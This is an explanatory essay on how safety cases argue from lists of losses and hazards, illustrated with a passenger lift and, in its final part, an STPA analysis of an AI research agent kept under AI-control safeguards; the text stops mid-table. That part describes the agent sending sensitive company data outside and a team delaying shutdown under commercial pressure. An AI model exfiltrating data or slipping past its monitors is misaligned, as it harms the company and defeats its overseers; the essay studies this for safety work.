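# Decomposition and enumeration arguments in safety cases: from prevented losses and hazards to a deployment claim

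## What a safety case is, and what counts as a loss or a hazard

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough to use for a given purpose in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms write them, and since 2024 researchers, governments and AI companies have taken an interest in writing them for advanced AI models. The top-level claim in a safety case is the deployment claim, that the system is safe to deploy in this context, and the rest of the document supports it.

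Authors often argue that a system is safe by listing the outcomes that nobody would accept and the conditions that could cause each one, then showing that something prevents every item on the list. A decomposition argument supports a claim about a whole with claims about its parts. It is an enumeration argument when the parts are the items of a list, such as all losses or all hazards.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases are used to make decisions. The developer writes one before a major choice, such as whether to build, license or release a system. A reviewer, often an outside auditor, checks it and passes it to the decision-maker, which may be a company's board or a regulator. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. All parties start from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so a reviewer who finds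 the argument unconvincing need not prove that the system is dangerous.

A risk assessment estimates how likely various harms are and how bad they would be, and test results record what a system did under test. Both can serve as evidence in a safety case, but neither explains why the evidence is enough. If a lift's brake held a full load in a test, for example, the building owner still needs a reason to think that a good brake, along with whatever else engineers have checked, keeps passengers alive. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative target for an AI system is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That rate is too low to observe, since a single event would take about ten million years of operation on average, so a safety case needs an argument that connects the test results to the target.

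AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer who shows that it followed its framework must also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

Safety engineers build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence, and usually draw it as a tree with the deployment claim at the top. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false, such as "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". This example comes from *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, in which the safety consultancy Adelard explains the notation it developed. Evidence is the test report or analysis at the bottom of the tree, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The other usual notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN),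 is defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). GSN users write "goal" for a claim, "strategy" for an argument and "solution" for evidence, and they add boxes for context and assumptions. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, calls GSN the most common notation and traces both notations to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday argument in the 1950s. Hawkins also notes that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it.

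### The terms, on a passenger lift

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines the vocabulary of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that starts from who controls what. A lift in an office building can illustrate the terms.

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, stated without reference to its causes. For a lift's passengers, the obvious loss is death or injury. The building's owner might add damage to property or a week without a working lift. Brake failure is a cause, so it does not count as a loss. Stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins, and Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to write down any that they deliberately leave out.

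A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions in it, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. For the lift, an analyst might write:

- H-1: The cabin moves while its doors are open.
- H-2: A landing door is open with no cabin behind it.
- H-3: People in a stationary cabin cannot get out.

H-3 is a nuisance on most days, but it counts as a hazard because it can kill people in a burning building. The fire itself is not on the list because the lift's designers cannot control it, whereas they can control whether the doors open. A hazard also has to be a state that the designers want to prevent altogether. "The cabin hangs ten floors above the ground" is therefore not a hazard, even though a fall from there would be fatal, because a lift that never left the ground would be useless.

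Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the cabin must not move while its doors are open". Constraints can be in tension with one another. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) gives an example with two car-door hazards, in which a passenger opens a door while the car is moving, or cannot open a door while the car is standing still. If MV means "the car is moving" and DL means "the doors are locked", the constraints are MV ⇒ DL and ¬MV ⇒ ¬DL. Together they give MV ⇔ DL, which means the doors are locked exactly when the car is moving. Using this rule to deal with H-3 in a lift would create a new danger, because a cabin stopped between floors is standing still, and unlocking its doors would let passengers climb out over an open shaft.

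A control action is a command by which a person, team or program influences the process it controls. The lift's software commands the motor and the doors. A technician switches the lift into maintenance mode, and a building manager takes it out of service. An unsafe control action is one of these commands in a context where it will lead to a hazard, again assuming the worst surroundings. The context does most of the work in that definition, since "open the doors" is what a lift should do many times a day. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways for a command to be unsafe:

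| What is wrong with the command | Example in the lift | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Its absence | The software does not open the doors after the cabin reaches a floor during a fire | H-3 |
| Its presence | The software opens a landing door while the cabin is at another floor | H-2 |
| Its timing | The software starts the motor before the doors have closed | H-1 |
| Its duration | The software keeps the motor running after the doors begin to open | H-1 |

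Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, meaning that they cover every form an unsafe command can take. An analyst can still miss a context in which "start the motor" would be dangerous, and most of the difficulty is in finding those contexts.

A loss scenario describes what could cause a hazard. Some scenarios explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. For example, a worn switch signals that a lift's doors are shut, so the software starts the motor while they are still open. In other scenarios, the command is correct but something goes wrong afterwards. The software applies the brake, for instance, but there is oil on it, and the cabin slides past the floor with its doors open. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, also includes scenarios in which the system carries out a correct command badly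 or does not respond to it as expected.

### A broken part or a state of the system

Many engineers use "hazard" more loosely, for any source of harm, and often for a part that breaks. Both usages can appear in the same paper. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, introduce hazards as "potential sources of harm" and later, when they explain STPA, as system states or conditions.

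Leveson and Thomas insist on the narrower sense of "hazard". They treat "brake failure", "hydraulic leak" and "operator is distracted" as possible causes of hazards, and warn that an analyst who starts by listing such causes will tend to overlook less obvious ones. In the lift example, an analyst who starts with "brake failure" may study only the brake. Starting with the hazard "the cabin moves while its doors are open" requires the analyst to also consider the door switch, the software and a technician who bypassed the switch and forgot to restore it.

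Their stronger reason is that accidents can happen when nothing has broken. On their account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, sensors on the landing legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software took the signals for a touchdown and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface, as it was supposed to do on landing. A list of broken parts would not have included this cause. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the same is true of AI, since each AI in a larger system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard.

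Other safety cases use "hazard" to mean something close to an injury. In a worked example of an insulin pump, Hawkins divides the argument among three hazards: dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. An STPA analyst would probably class these as closer to losses. So "we have dealt with every hazard" can mean that no part will break, that the system will stay out of certain states, or that the patient will not suffer certain kinds of harm, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

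### Three methods for finding hazards and their causes

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes. For example, the analyst writes "cabin moves with doors open" at the top and lists what could cause it below, joining causes with AND if several must coincide and with OR if any one is enough. If the causes are random failures with known rates, the analyst can combine their probabilities to estimate the probability of the top event.

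Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes the other way, from a component's failure up to its effects. The analyst takes each part of the lift in turn, asks how it could fail, and traces the consequences for the whole lift. The method works well as long as parts behave in the assembled system as they do alone. Leveson and Thomas think software has made that assumption much less reliable.

In STPA, the analyst first identifies losses and hazards, then models who commands what and what feedback they get. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe, and then what could cause it to be given or carried out wrongly. The model includes both people and software, so the analysis covers a technician's forgetfulness and a programmer's wrong assumption as well as a snapped cable.

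Rismani and colleagues trace the first two methods to military technology from the 1940s and to the Apollo programme. STPA is much newer and is based on an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s.

### From reactors to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe this as part of a change in which regulators set goals and left operators to argue that they had met them, instead of prescribing designs. Other British industries followed after disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died.

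The same flexibility attracts people who work on AI, where a detailed rulebook would soon be out of date. Makers of self-driving cars were already using safety cases when Buhl and colleagues proposed them in October 2024 for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it cannot cause the harm. Their sketch divides that claim into a set of red lines and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. They did not claim that such an argument would be sufficient, even for near-future systems.

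The older idea has to be broadened to fit a general-purpose model. The definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56, which Habli and colleagues quote, calls for a specific application in a specific operating environment. A lift has both, but a chatbot open to anyone with an account has neither in the usual sense. Buhl and colleagues answer that the setting can be a broad one, described by who has access and how. Habli and colleagues object that the frontier work has concentrated on model capabilities, almost exclusively for large-scale harms, and has paid too little attention to the settings where a model will eventually be used, such as a hospital or vehicle. The objection matters for any list of hazards because STPA requires the system and its boundary to be defined before the list can be written.

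There is also an older dispute about whether safety cases work at all. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. Leveson is one of the best-known critics. According to Hawkins's summary, her objections include confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook evidence against it.

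Hawkins says a safety case should demonstrate that all of the system's hazards have been identified and that the risk from each has been sufficiently reduced. In his insulin pump example, the argument covers "identified credible hazards", which he defines as those in the hazard log. If the log omits a hazard, every claim supporting the argument can be true and the pump can still kill someone.

The lift has the same weakness. Suppose its owner proves that H-1, H-2 and H-3 never occur. A woman steps into the cabin with a dog's lead wound round her wrist, but the dog stays on the landing. The doors close on the lead, which is too thin for the sensor to detect, and the cabin starts to move. She is about to be badly hurt, even though the doors are shut and every part is working. In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument.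 The lead is a defeater for the coverage claim, which is the claim that the list leaves out nothing that matters. The owner could add a fourth hazard, but would then face the same doubt about a fifth. We therefore need to establish what must be true for "safe to deploy" to follow from "every listed hazard is prevented".

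## When preventing every item on a list establishes the claim above it

Suppose the lift's owner lists three losses and argues that none of them will happen:

1. The lift will not kill or injure anyone.
2. The lift will not damage the building.
3. The lift will not be out of service for a week.
4. No other outcome would be unacceptable to the people with a stake in the lift.
5. Therefore the lift is safe to put into service.

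Line 4 is the coverage claim. Without it, lines 1 to 3 could all be true of a lift whose buttons are too high for anyone in a wheelchair to reach. A tenant who finds that unacceptable has good reason to reject line 5.

The same form works for any system. If L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ are the listed losses, the argument is:

- None of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ will occur.
- Every unacceptable outcome is one of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ.
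- Therefore no unacceptable outcome will occur.

This argument is deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If nothing on the list will occur (the first premise) and every unacceptable outcome is on the list (the second), then no unacceptable outcome will occur. But the form of the argument gives no reason to believe either premise.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, sets two conditions for such a step to be deductive. The list must be complete, and the claim must distribute over its items, meaning that it holds for the whole whenever it holds for every item. "Will not occur" distributes, but "carries an acceptable risk" does not. If the owner accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year from each of 100 hazards, the total could be close to 1 in 100. In his insulin pump example, Hawkins defines "adequately safe"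 to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. His claim distributes by definition, but it sets no numerical limit on the pump's total risk.

### From losses down to causes

The claim "The lift will not kill or injure anyone" is too broad to test directly, so the owner supports it with a list of hazards, and supports the claim about each hazard with a list of causes. Each list needs its own coverage claim.

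| List | Items | Coverage claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Injury, damage to the building, a week without a lift | No other outcome is unacceptable | A wheelchair user cannot reach the buttons |
| Hazards that lead to injury | H-1 (moving with doors open), H-2 (landing door open with no cabin), H-3 (people cannot get out) | The lift cannot hurt anyone unless one of these occurs | The doors close on a dog's lead |
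| Causes of H-1 | Worn door switch, oil on the brake, a switch that a technician bypassed | Nothing else can move the cabin while its doors are open | Too many people step in, and their weight drags the cabin down |

These coverage claims need different kinds of evidence. Tenants can tell the owner which outcomes they would not accept, but they probably don't know how a brake slips. A lift engineer may know every way a brake can slip but may never have thought about wheelchair users. The owner would learn nothing about the dog's lead from even a flawless analysis of what could cause H-1.

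The number of coverage claims grows with the lists. The owner needs one for the list of losses, one for each loss's list of hazards and one for each hazard's list of causes. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, shows that a single hazard can lead to several losses, so the owner can count each hazard once even if it appears under several losses. Three losses and five distinct hazards therefore require 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 coverage claims. Listing the causes of those causes would add more.

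The owner can sometimes shorten the argument by blocking a hazard directly. For example, a relay that cuts the motor's power whenever a door is open protects against every software error that could start the motor, including those nobody has thought of. The owner then doesn't need a complete list of these errors. But the relay cannot stop an overloaded cabin from sinking, so the owner still needs a coverage claim about the ways a cabin can move without its motor.

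### What the definition of a hazard leaves open

It may seem that the definition of a hazard already connects hazards to losses. It does, but in the opposite direction from the one that the safety case needs:

- **The definition:** if a listed hazard occurs in the worst surroundings, a loss follows.
- **The coverage claim:** if a loss occurs, a listed hazard came first.

Only the coverage claim lets the owner conclude that there will be no loss if none of the listed hazards occurs. That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, just as knowing that anyone who falls down the shaft gets hurt, and that nobody fell, doesn't show that nobody got hurt. In the example of the dog's lead, H-1, H-2 and H-3 all meet the definition, but a passenger can be injured when none of them has occurred.

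The definition helps decide whether an item belongs on the list. It rules out "the cabin is painted green", for instance, because green paint wouldn't lead to an injury in any surroundings. But a list containing only H-2 would meet the definition as well as one containing all three hazards.

Adding "or anything else that could hurt someone" to the end of a list makes the coverage claim true by definition. But the owner then has to show that "anything else" will not occur, which is just as hard as showing that the original list was complete.

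Another way is to divide the possibilities logically. The cabin is either moving or still, and its doors are either open or closed, so an analyst who examines all four combinations has not missed any. However, the accident with the lead happens while the cabin is moving with its doors closed, which is how a lift normally travels. To find it, the analyst would have to ask a third question, whether anything is caught in the doors. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations, so three questions give eight and twenty give more than a million.

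A list made this way is therefore complete only relative to the questions the analyst thought to ask. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of engineers who argue that part of an aircraft is safe in three modes (in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two). They also have to assume that there are no other modes, and they need grounds for this coverage claim just as they do for the claim about each mode.

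### Why the items may overlap

A cabin that leaves a floor with both sets of doors open is moving with its doors open (H-1) and leaves an open landing door behind it (H-2). This overlap does not weaken the argument, because the coverage claim requires only that every route to an injury pass through at least one listed hazard. Preventing each hazard also prevents the two from occurring together.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, say that anyone who divides an argument among hazards should justify that the cases are "disjoint and complete". Two hazards then require three cases: hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and both together. There might be a further case in which a hazard recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. They ask for disjoint cases partly because they calculate confidence by weighting each case by its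 share of the risk, and overlapping cases would distort the weights.

Combinations also matter for a practical reason when the owner cannot prevent an event and claims only that the lift copes with it. For example, in a fire the lift might return to the ground floor and open its doors, while in a power cut a battery might take it to the nearest floor and open them there. Each plan works on its own, but a fire can also cut the power, and the nearest floor may be the one that is burning. Showing that the lift copes with each event separately does not show that it copes with both together, so the combination needs its own case.

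### Safe parts in an unsafe lift

The lists so far have covered things that could go wrong with the lift as a whole. Authors can also split a claim by component, arguing that the door sensor, the door controller and the motor are each safe and that the lift is therefore safe. A complete parts list is much easier to produce than a complete list of hazards, because the manufacturer can check the drawings.

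The trouble is that "is safe" does not distribute over components. "Contains no asbestos" does, since a lift made entirely of asbestos-free parts is free of asbestos. Consider three parts that each follow a sensible rule:

- The door sensor signals an obstruction whenever something breaks a beam of light across the doorway.
- The door controller keeps the doors open while it receives that signal.
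- The motor does not run while the doors are open.

Now suppose the lift stops at a floor that is on fire. Thick smoke breaks the beam, so the doors stay open and the motor cannot run. The passengers are stuck there even though every part is working as designed, so an engineer who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong.

*Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) describes a mobile robot that could likewise kill someone without any component failing, because its designers gave it no function for stopping early when an obstacle is moving. Gleirscher and Kugele regard safety as emerging from a system and its environment together. Their survey of two decades of work on safety designs and arguments also found too little research on how to divide a system's safety into separate local concerns.

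Splitting by outcome avoids part of the problem. "The lift never holds passengers at a burning floor" is a claim about the whole lift, so an engineer investigating it has to consider how the sensor, controller and motor behave together. But someone must first think to list that outcome.

A safety case split by component needs an additional argument about how the components fit together. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) proposes writing a contract for each component that records what it guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings, including the other components. Engineers then argue separately that each assumption holds. In an example with three components, the safety case has eight modules: one for the system, one for each component, and four for the links between assumptions and guarantees.

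The smoke problem would show up in one of those links. The sensor guarantees a signal if there is an obstruction, but the door controller assumes that any signal means an obstruction. The assumption does not follow from the guarantee, because smoke also triggers the signal. An engineer checking the link could spot this if someone had written the assumption down. McGeorge and Glomsrud rely on a separate method to establish that the contracts are complete, so splitting by component still requires a coverage claim.

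### The building blocks of an argument

In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) studied the structure of real safety cases and derived five standard steps, called blocks, for the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation. One of these blocks splits a claim into parts.

| Block | What the author does | Example from the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | Replaces "the lift is safe" with "the chance that the lift injures someone is below 1 in 1,000 per year" |
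| Decomposition | Splits a claim into claims about parts or cases | Makes a separate claim about each of H-1, H-2 and H-3 |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | Adds up the probabilities of the hazards |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Argues that the installed brake will hold a full load because a brake of the same design did |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | Cites the factory's test report to show that the tested brake held a full load |

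Bloomfield and Rushby have since added a sixth block for steps that involve negation, which authors use when they argue against a claim.

A standard block makes it easier to see what the author has to justify. For the substitution in the table, the author must show that the two brakes are similar enough. For a decomposition, the justification includes a side claim, an extra premise stating the conditions under which the step is sound. According to *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a side claim typically states that the subclaims divide up the whole parent claim, or that the parent claim distributes over the listed components. The subclaims and the side claim should together entail the parent claim, and authors should flag any step where they do not. When a decomposition is over the items of a list, the coverage claim belongs in the side claim.

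In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a software test was sound, supported by three subclaims: the means of judging the results was sound, the procedure was sound, and the testers tested the actual software rather than another version. These subclaims do not entail the claim by themselves, because something else could have spoiled the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side claim that nothing else threatens the test's soundness, and note that this side claim needs its own evidence, similar to a hazard analysis.

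A reviewer's doubt that the list is complete counts against the side claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats the top claim as unsupported until someone resolves such a doubt. Teams still designing the system can use a placeholder side claim, such as "something missing here", with no evidence behind it, to remind everyone that the step is unfinished.

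### Adding up the risk

In practice, few engineers would claim that a hazard will never occur. They are more likely to estimate a probability, and the argument then takes this form:

P(loss) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(Hₙ) + P(loss by a route off the list)

Every loss either involves a listed hazard or does not, so the terms on the right cover all the possibilities. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. If hazards overlap, the sum counts some accidents twice and overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

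Suppose a system has five listed hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a year. Together they contribute at most 0.0005 to the yearly probability of a loss. Suppose also that the list has a 10% chance of being incomplete and, if it is, a loss by some unlisted route has a 5% chance of occurring each year. That adds 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, ten times the maximum contribution from the listed hazards.

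| | Listed hazards | Routes off the list | Upper limit on the risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0055 |
| Each listed hazard becomes ten times rarer | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.00505 |
| The chance of an incomplete list falls from 10% to 1% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Making every listed hazard ten times rarer could take a huge engineering project, but would lower the limit here by only about 8%. A better search for missing hazards could lower it by more than 80% if the search justified reducing the chance of an incomplete list to 1%.

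The 10% is the hardest number in this calculation to support. A hazard's probability can sometimes be estimated from failure records, but a list is either complete or it is not, so the 10% expresses how unsure the analysts are that theirs is complete. Statistical methods can sometimes help to estimate what a list has missed. When they cannot, the 10% may be little more than a guess, even though it is the largest number in the calculation, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

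Stricter targets make the problem worse. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative target of one in ten million per year. If an incomplete list carried a 5% chance of catastrophe per year, meeting that target would require the chance of an incomplete list to be below two in a million, even if the listed hazards posed no risk. It is hard to imagine a search for hazards that would justify so much confidence in a list for a new kind of system.

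Doubt also builds up across the claims in a safety case. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and its author is 99% confident in each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the author is only 90% confident in one of the 20, such as a coverage claim, that probability falls to about 74%. To be 99% confident in all 20, the author would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

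If the claims are not independent, the author can add up the doubts instead. If each of twenty claims has a 1% chance of being false, the total is 20%, so the chance that every claim is true is at least 80%. The 20% is an upper limit on the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of an accident. If a claim is false, the safety case no longer supports its conclusion, but the lift may still run for years without hurting anyone.

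Bloomfield and Rushby recommended both calculations in 2020, but in their 2025 report they no longer recommend either for general use. The calculated confidence falls with every level of the argument and hardly depends on how the argument is built. It can also mislead when several subclaims support the same conclusion by different means, because such extra evidence should increase confidence. Their newer method treats these cases separately, but it still multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim, so doubt about coverage limits confidence in the conclusion.

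### Whether the steps should be deductive

Safety researchers disagree about whether an argument with so much uncertainty in it should take a deductive form. The alternative is an inductive argument, whose conclusion is only probable. The owner of the lift could write the same argument either way:

- **Deductive:** H-1, H-2 and H-3 will not occur. Nobody can be hurt unless one of them occurs. Therefore nobody will be hurt.
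- **Inductive:** H-1, H-2 and H-3 will not occur. Competent engineers searched for other hazards and found none. Therefore it is likely that nobody will be hurt.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the deductive version, arguing in their 2020 paper that with deductive steps "doubts have nowhere to hide". A reviewer who worries about a missing hazard can point to the second sentence and ask for evidence. In the inductive version, every sentence may be true even if the list is incomplete, so the reviewer has to question how strongly the sentences support the conclusion, which is harder to settle. Rushby observes that logic provides a clear standard for assessing deductive arguments, but there is no generally accepted method for assessing inductive ones.

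Rushby also regrets Toulmin's influence on safety cases. In logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Rushby says Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter because he was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby thinks safety cases may need to adapt classical logic but should not abandon it.

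Hawkins takes the inductive side and builds on Toulmin. In Toulmin's scheme, a warrant is the reason for moving from the data to the claim, a qualifier indicates how probable the claim is, and a rebuttal describes circumstances in which the claim might not be true. In Hawkins's method, people writing safety cases should look for rebuttals and other challenges at every step. In the insulin pump example, one challenge is evidence that the hazard log is incomplete. Earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials, but the log did not include allergic reactions.

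Hawkins has the developers add the missing hazard, but he does not treat the corrected log as complete. He also asks for an argument about the process that produced the log and a way for users to report new hazards once the pump is in use. He keeps the process argument separate from the main risk argument because he thinks mixing the two makes a safety case long and hard to follow. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who also draw on Toulmin, disagree. They justify each step within the main argument and see no need for a separate confidence argument. In their view, the validity of a conclusion is undefined if nobody has stated why the step to it is justified. Their approach is similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's use of side claims.

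One objection to the deductive approach is that safety claims cannot be proved with certainty. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. They require the premises to be reasonable or plausible, and treat the conclusion as no more certain than the premises. They also allow inductive steps where a deductive one seems impossible, provided that whoever writes the safety case acknowledges the gap. One of their own examples, about a method of combining test results with experts' estimates, has such a gap. They list two reasons for doubting the estimates and consider a side claim that these are the only sources of doubt. They say they are not sure this claim is true, and add "other doubts" to the list.

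Another criticism concerns putting numbers on arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and showed, by altering the inventors' own examples, that every method could produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway also worried that numbers give a false impression of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not affect their 2025 method, partly because they check an argument's logic before assigning any numbers to it. They regard the numbers as a supplement, useful mainly for comparing costs and finding weak spots. The criticism is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 82%, but it does not show that the steps themselves should be inductive.

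For arguments based on lists, the deductive form seems better because it makes the author write down the coverage claim. But any list of hazards, however careless, becomes a deductive argument once its author adds "and there are no others". The makers of the insulin pump could have added that claim before anyone mentioned allergic reactions, and the argument would have been valid. To judge whether the claim was true, a reviewer would have needed to know how the makers had searched for hazards and whether they had looked at problems with earlier pumps.

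## An AI research agent: from six losses to the causes behind them

STPA is a set procedure for finding the causes of losses, starting from a model of who commands what. In 2025 Mylius tried it on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and proposed an eight-step pattern for turning the results into a safety case. The deployment is imaginary, but the example runs from the claim that the agent is safe to deploy down to the reasons a team might hesitate to switch it off.

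The agent is a large language model that writes code and runs experiments for the company's developers. It can read and change files in an internal code repository and browse the web. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so other models and human auditors check its work. A staff team maintains these safeguards and can shut the deployment down. Mylius took the set-up from a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched earlier in 2025 for "AI control". In that field, "control" means safeguards that should hold even if an AI is trying to cause harm, whereas in STPA it means constraining how a process or another controller behaves, usually by giving commands.

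### Six losses and eighteen hazards

The first step in STPA is to define the losses and hazards. Mylius begins with six losses:

- L1: unauthorised loss of intellectual property
- L2: loss of research productivity
- L3: loss of reputation
- L4: financial loss
- L5: a legal or compliance violation
- L6: loss of the company's capacity to operate

All six losses are losses to the company. Harm to the public counts only if it causes the company financial loss, reputational damage or legal trouble, so a case built on this list would show only that the agent is safe for the company. Mylius says that a full analysis might include other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security. Leveson and Thomas recommend identifying the stakeholders, asking what each one values and turning each answer into a loss. This procedure cannot show that the analyst asked every stakeholder, and in practice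 developers and regulators decide whose losses count.

Mylius shows four of the 18 hazards and follows one, H1, in which the agent sends sensitive data to someone outside the company. H1 can lead to losses L1, L3, L4 and L5. The analysis takes its hazards from a threat model, an account of what might go wrong and how, which it assumes the company already has. Because the hazards come from this model and the losses come from stakeholders, STPA supplies no coverage at the top two levels of the argument. If either list is incomplete, the later steps start from an incomplete list.

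All four hazards that Mylius shows are things the agent does, but L1 covers any unauthorised loss of intellectual property. An employee who takes the code to a competitor would cause L1 without causing H1. Unless some of the other 14 hazards cover people, the safety case can support only the claim that the agent will not cause the loss. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe hazards as states of the whole system, without naming components. "Sensitive data leaves the company without permission" would follow that advice and cover both the employee and the agent. Leveson and Thomas also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long one.

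### Who can stop the agent

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of controllers and the processes they control. The controllers with the most authority are at the top, commands run down the diagram, and feedback runs up it. Each controller has a way of deciding what to do, which for people may be a procedure or their own judgement. It also has a process model, which is what it assumes about the process it controls. Accidents often start with a wrong process model, as when a driver thinks a car is in park but it is in reverse.

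Mylius lists 14 elements, including people, teams and programs, and only the internet lies outside the system boundary. The control actions are numbered up to at least 24. One is the team's power to shut down the deployment. The team relies on feedback from monitoring, and its process model includes whether the agent is trying to send data out.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. For the shutdown, Mylius gives one answer to each of STPA's four questions:

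| Question | Unsafe version of the shutdown |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The team does not shut the deployment down when data is leaving |
| What if someone gives it? | The team shuts the deployment down when no data has left |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The team delays the shutdown after an attempt to send data out |
| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The team keeps the deployment shut down for too long after dealing with the problem |

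These questions cover every form an unsafe command can take. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the command may be wrong in itself, come at the wrong time, or last too long or end too soon. Leveson and Thomas put commands that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction under "given", so these commands need no fifth question.

However, the answers to each question are not exhaustive. A command can last too long or end too soon, but Mylius's table of examples includes only a shutdown that lasts too long. A shutdown ends too soon if the agent is restarted before anyone has found out what happened, and this is probably the more dangerous mistake for H1. A longer list might include it, but an analyst who has written one answer under every question can easily think the analysis is finished.

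The questions can also reveal gaps in the list of hazards. If an analyst finds an important unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas say a hazard may be missing. For example, if the agent is shut down for no reason, the company loses research time, which is L2. None of the four hazards that Mylius shows leads to L2, so if none of the other 14 does either, the list needs another hazard. This check can find only missing hazards that a command in the diagram can cause.

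### Why the shutdown comes too late

Mylius picks four unsafe control actions, each from a different control action, and develops one loss scenario for each. The shutdown scenario starts with a delayed shutdown, which Mylius links to 12 of the 18 hazards. In this scenario, the team detects an attempt to send data out, but the company is under commercial pressure to finish important research. The team therefore lets the agent continue under closer monitoring, and the data gets out.

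Mylius gives four causes for the delay:

- The company's research goals conflict with its security rules.
- The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough.
- Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- Decision-makers underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

No software has to fail for this to happen. An engineer who tested only the shutdown command would find that it worked.

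The research leaders in this scenario are not among the 14 entities Mylius lists. If Mylius had drawn them as a controller with a command such as "keep the agent running", the four questions would have applied to that command too. Mylius found the pressure anyway, presumably from knowing how companies behave. The paper elsewhere suggests extending the analysis to senior leadership and regulators to help prepare for serious incidents, but this scenario suggests that leadership also belongs in the basic model.

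### Eight steps from the claim to the evidence

In an appendix to the paper, Mylius turns the analysis into a safety case, adapting an approach that Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak described in 2024. By Mylius's account, engineers following that approach model the system in SysML, a formal language, and use a fixed pattern to develop each part of the STPA from that model. They then build a safety case from the results in Goal Structuring Notation, with every goal based on an STPA element. Mylius uses the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation instead.

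| Step | What the author does | The shutdown example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context | The research agent is safe to deploy inside the company |
| 2 | Divides that claim among the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable | The deployment is safe if none of the six losses happens |
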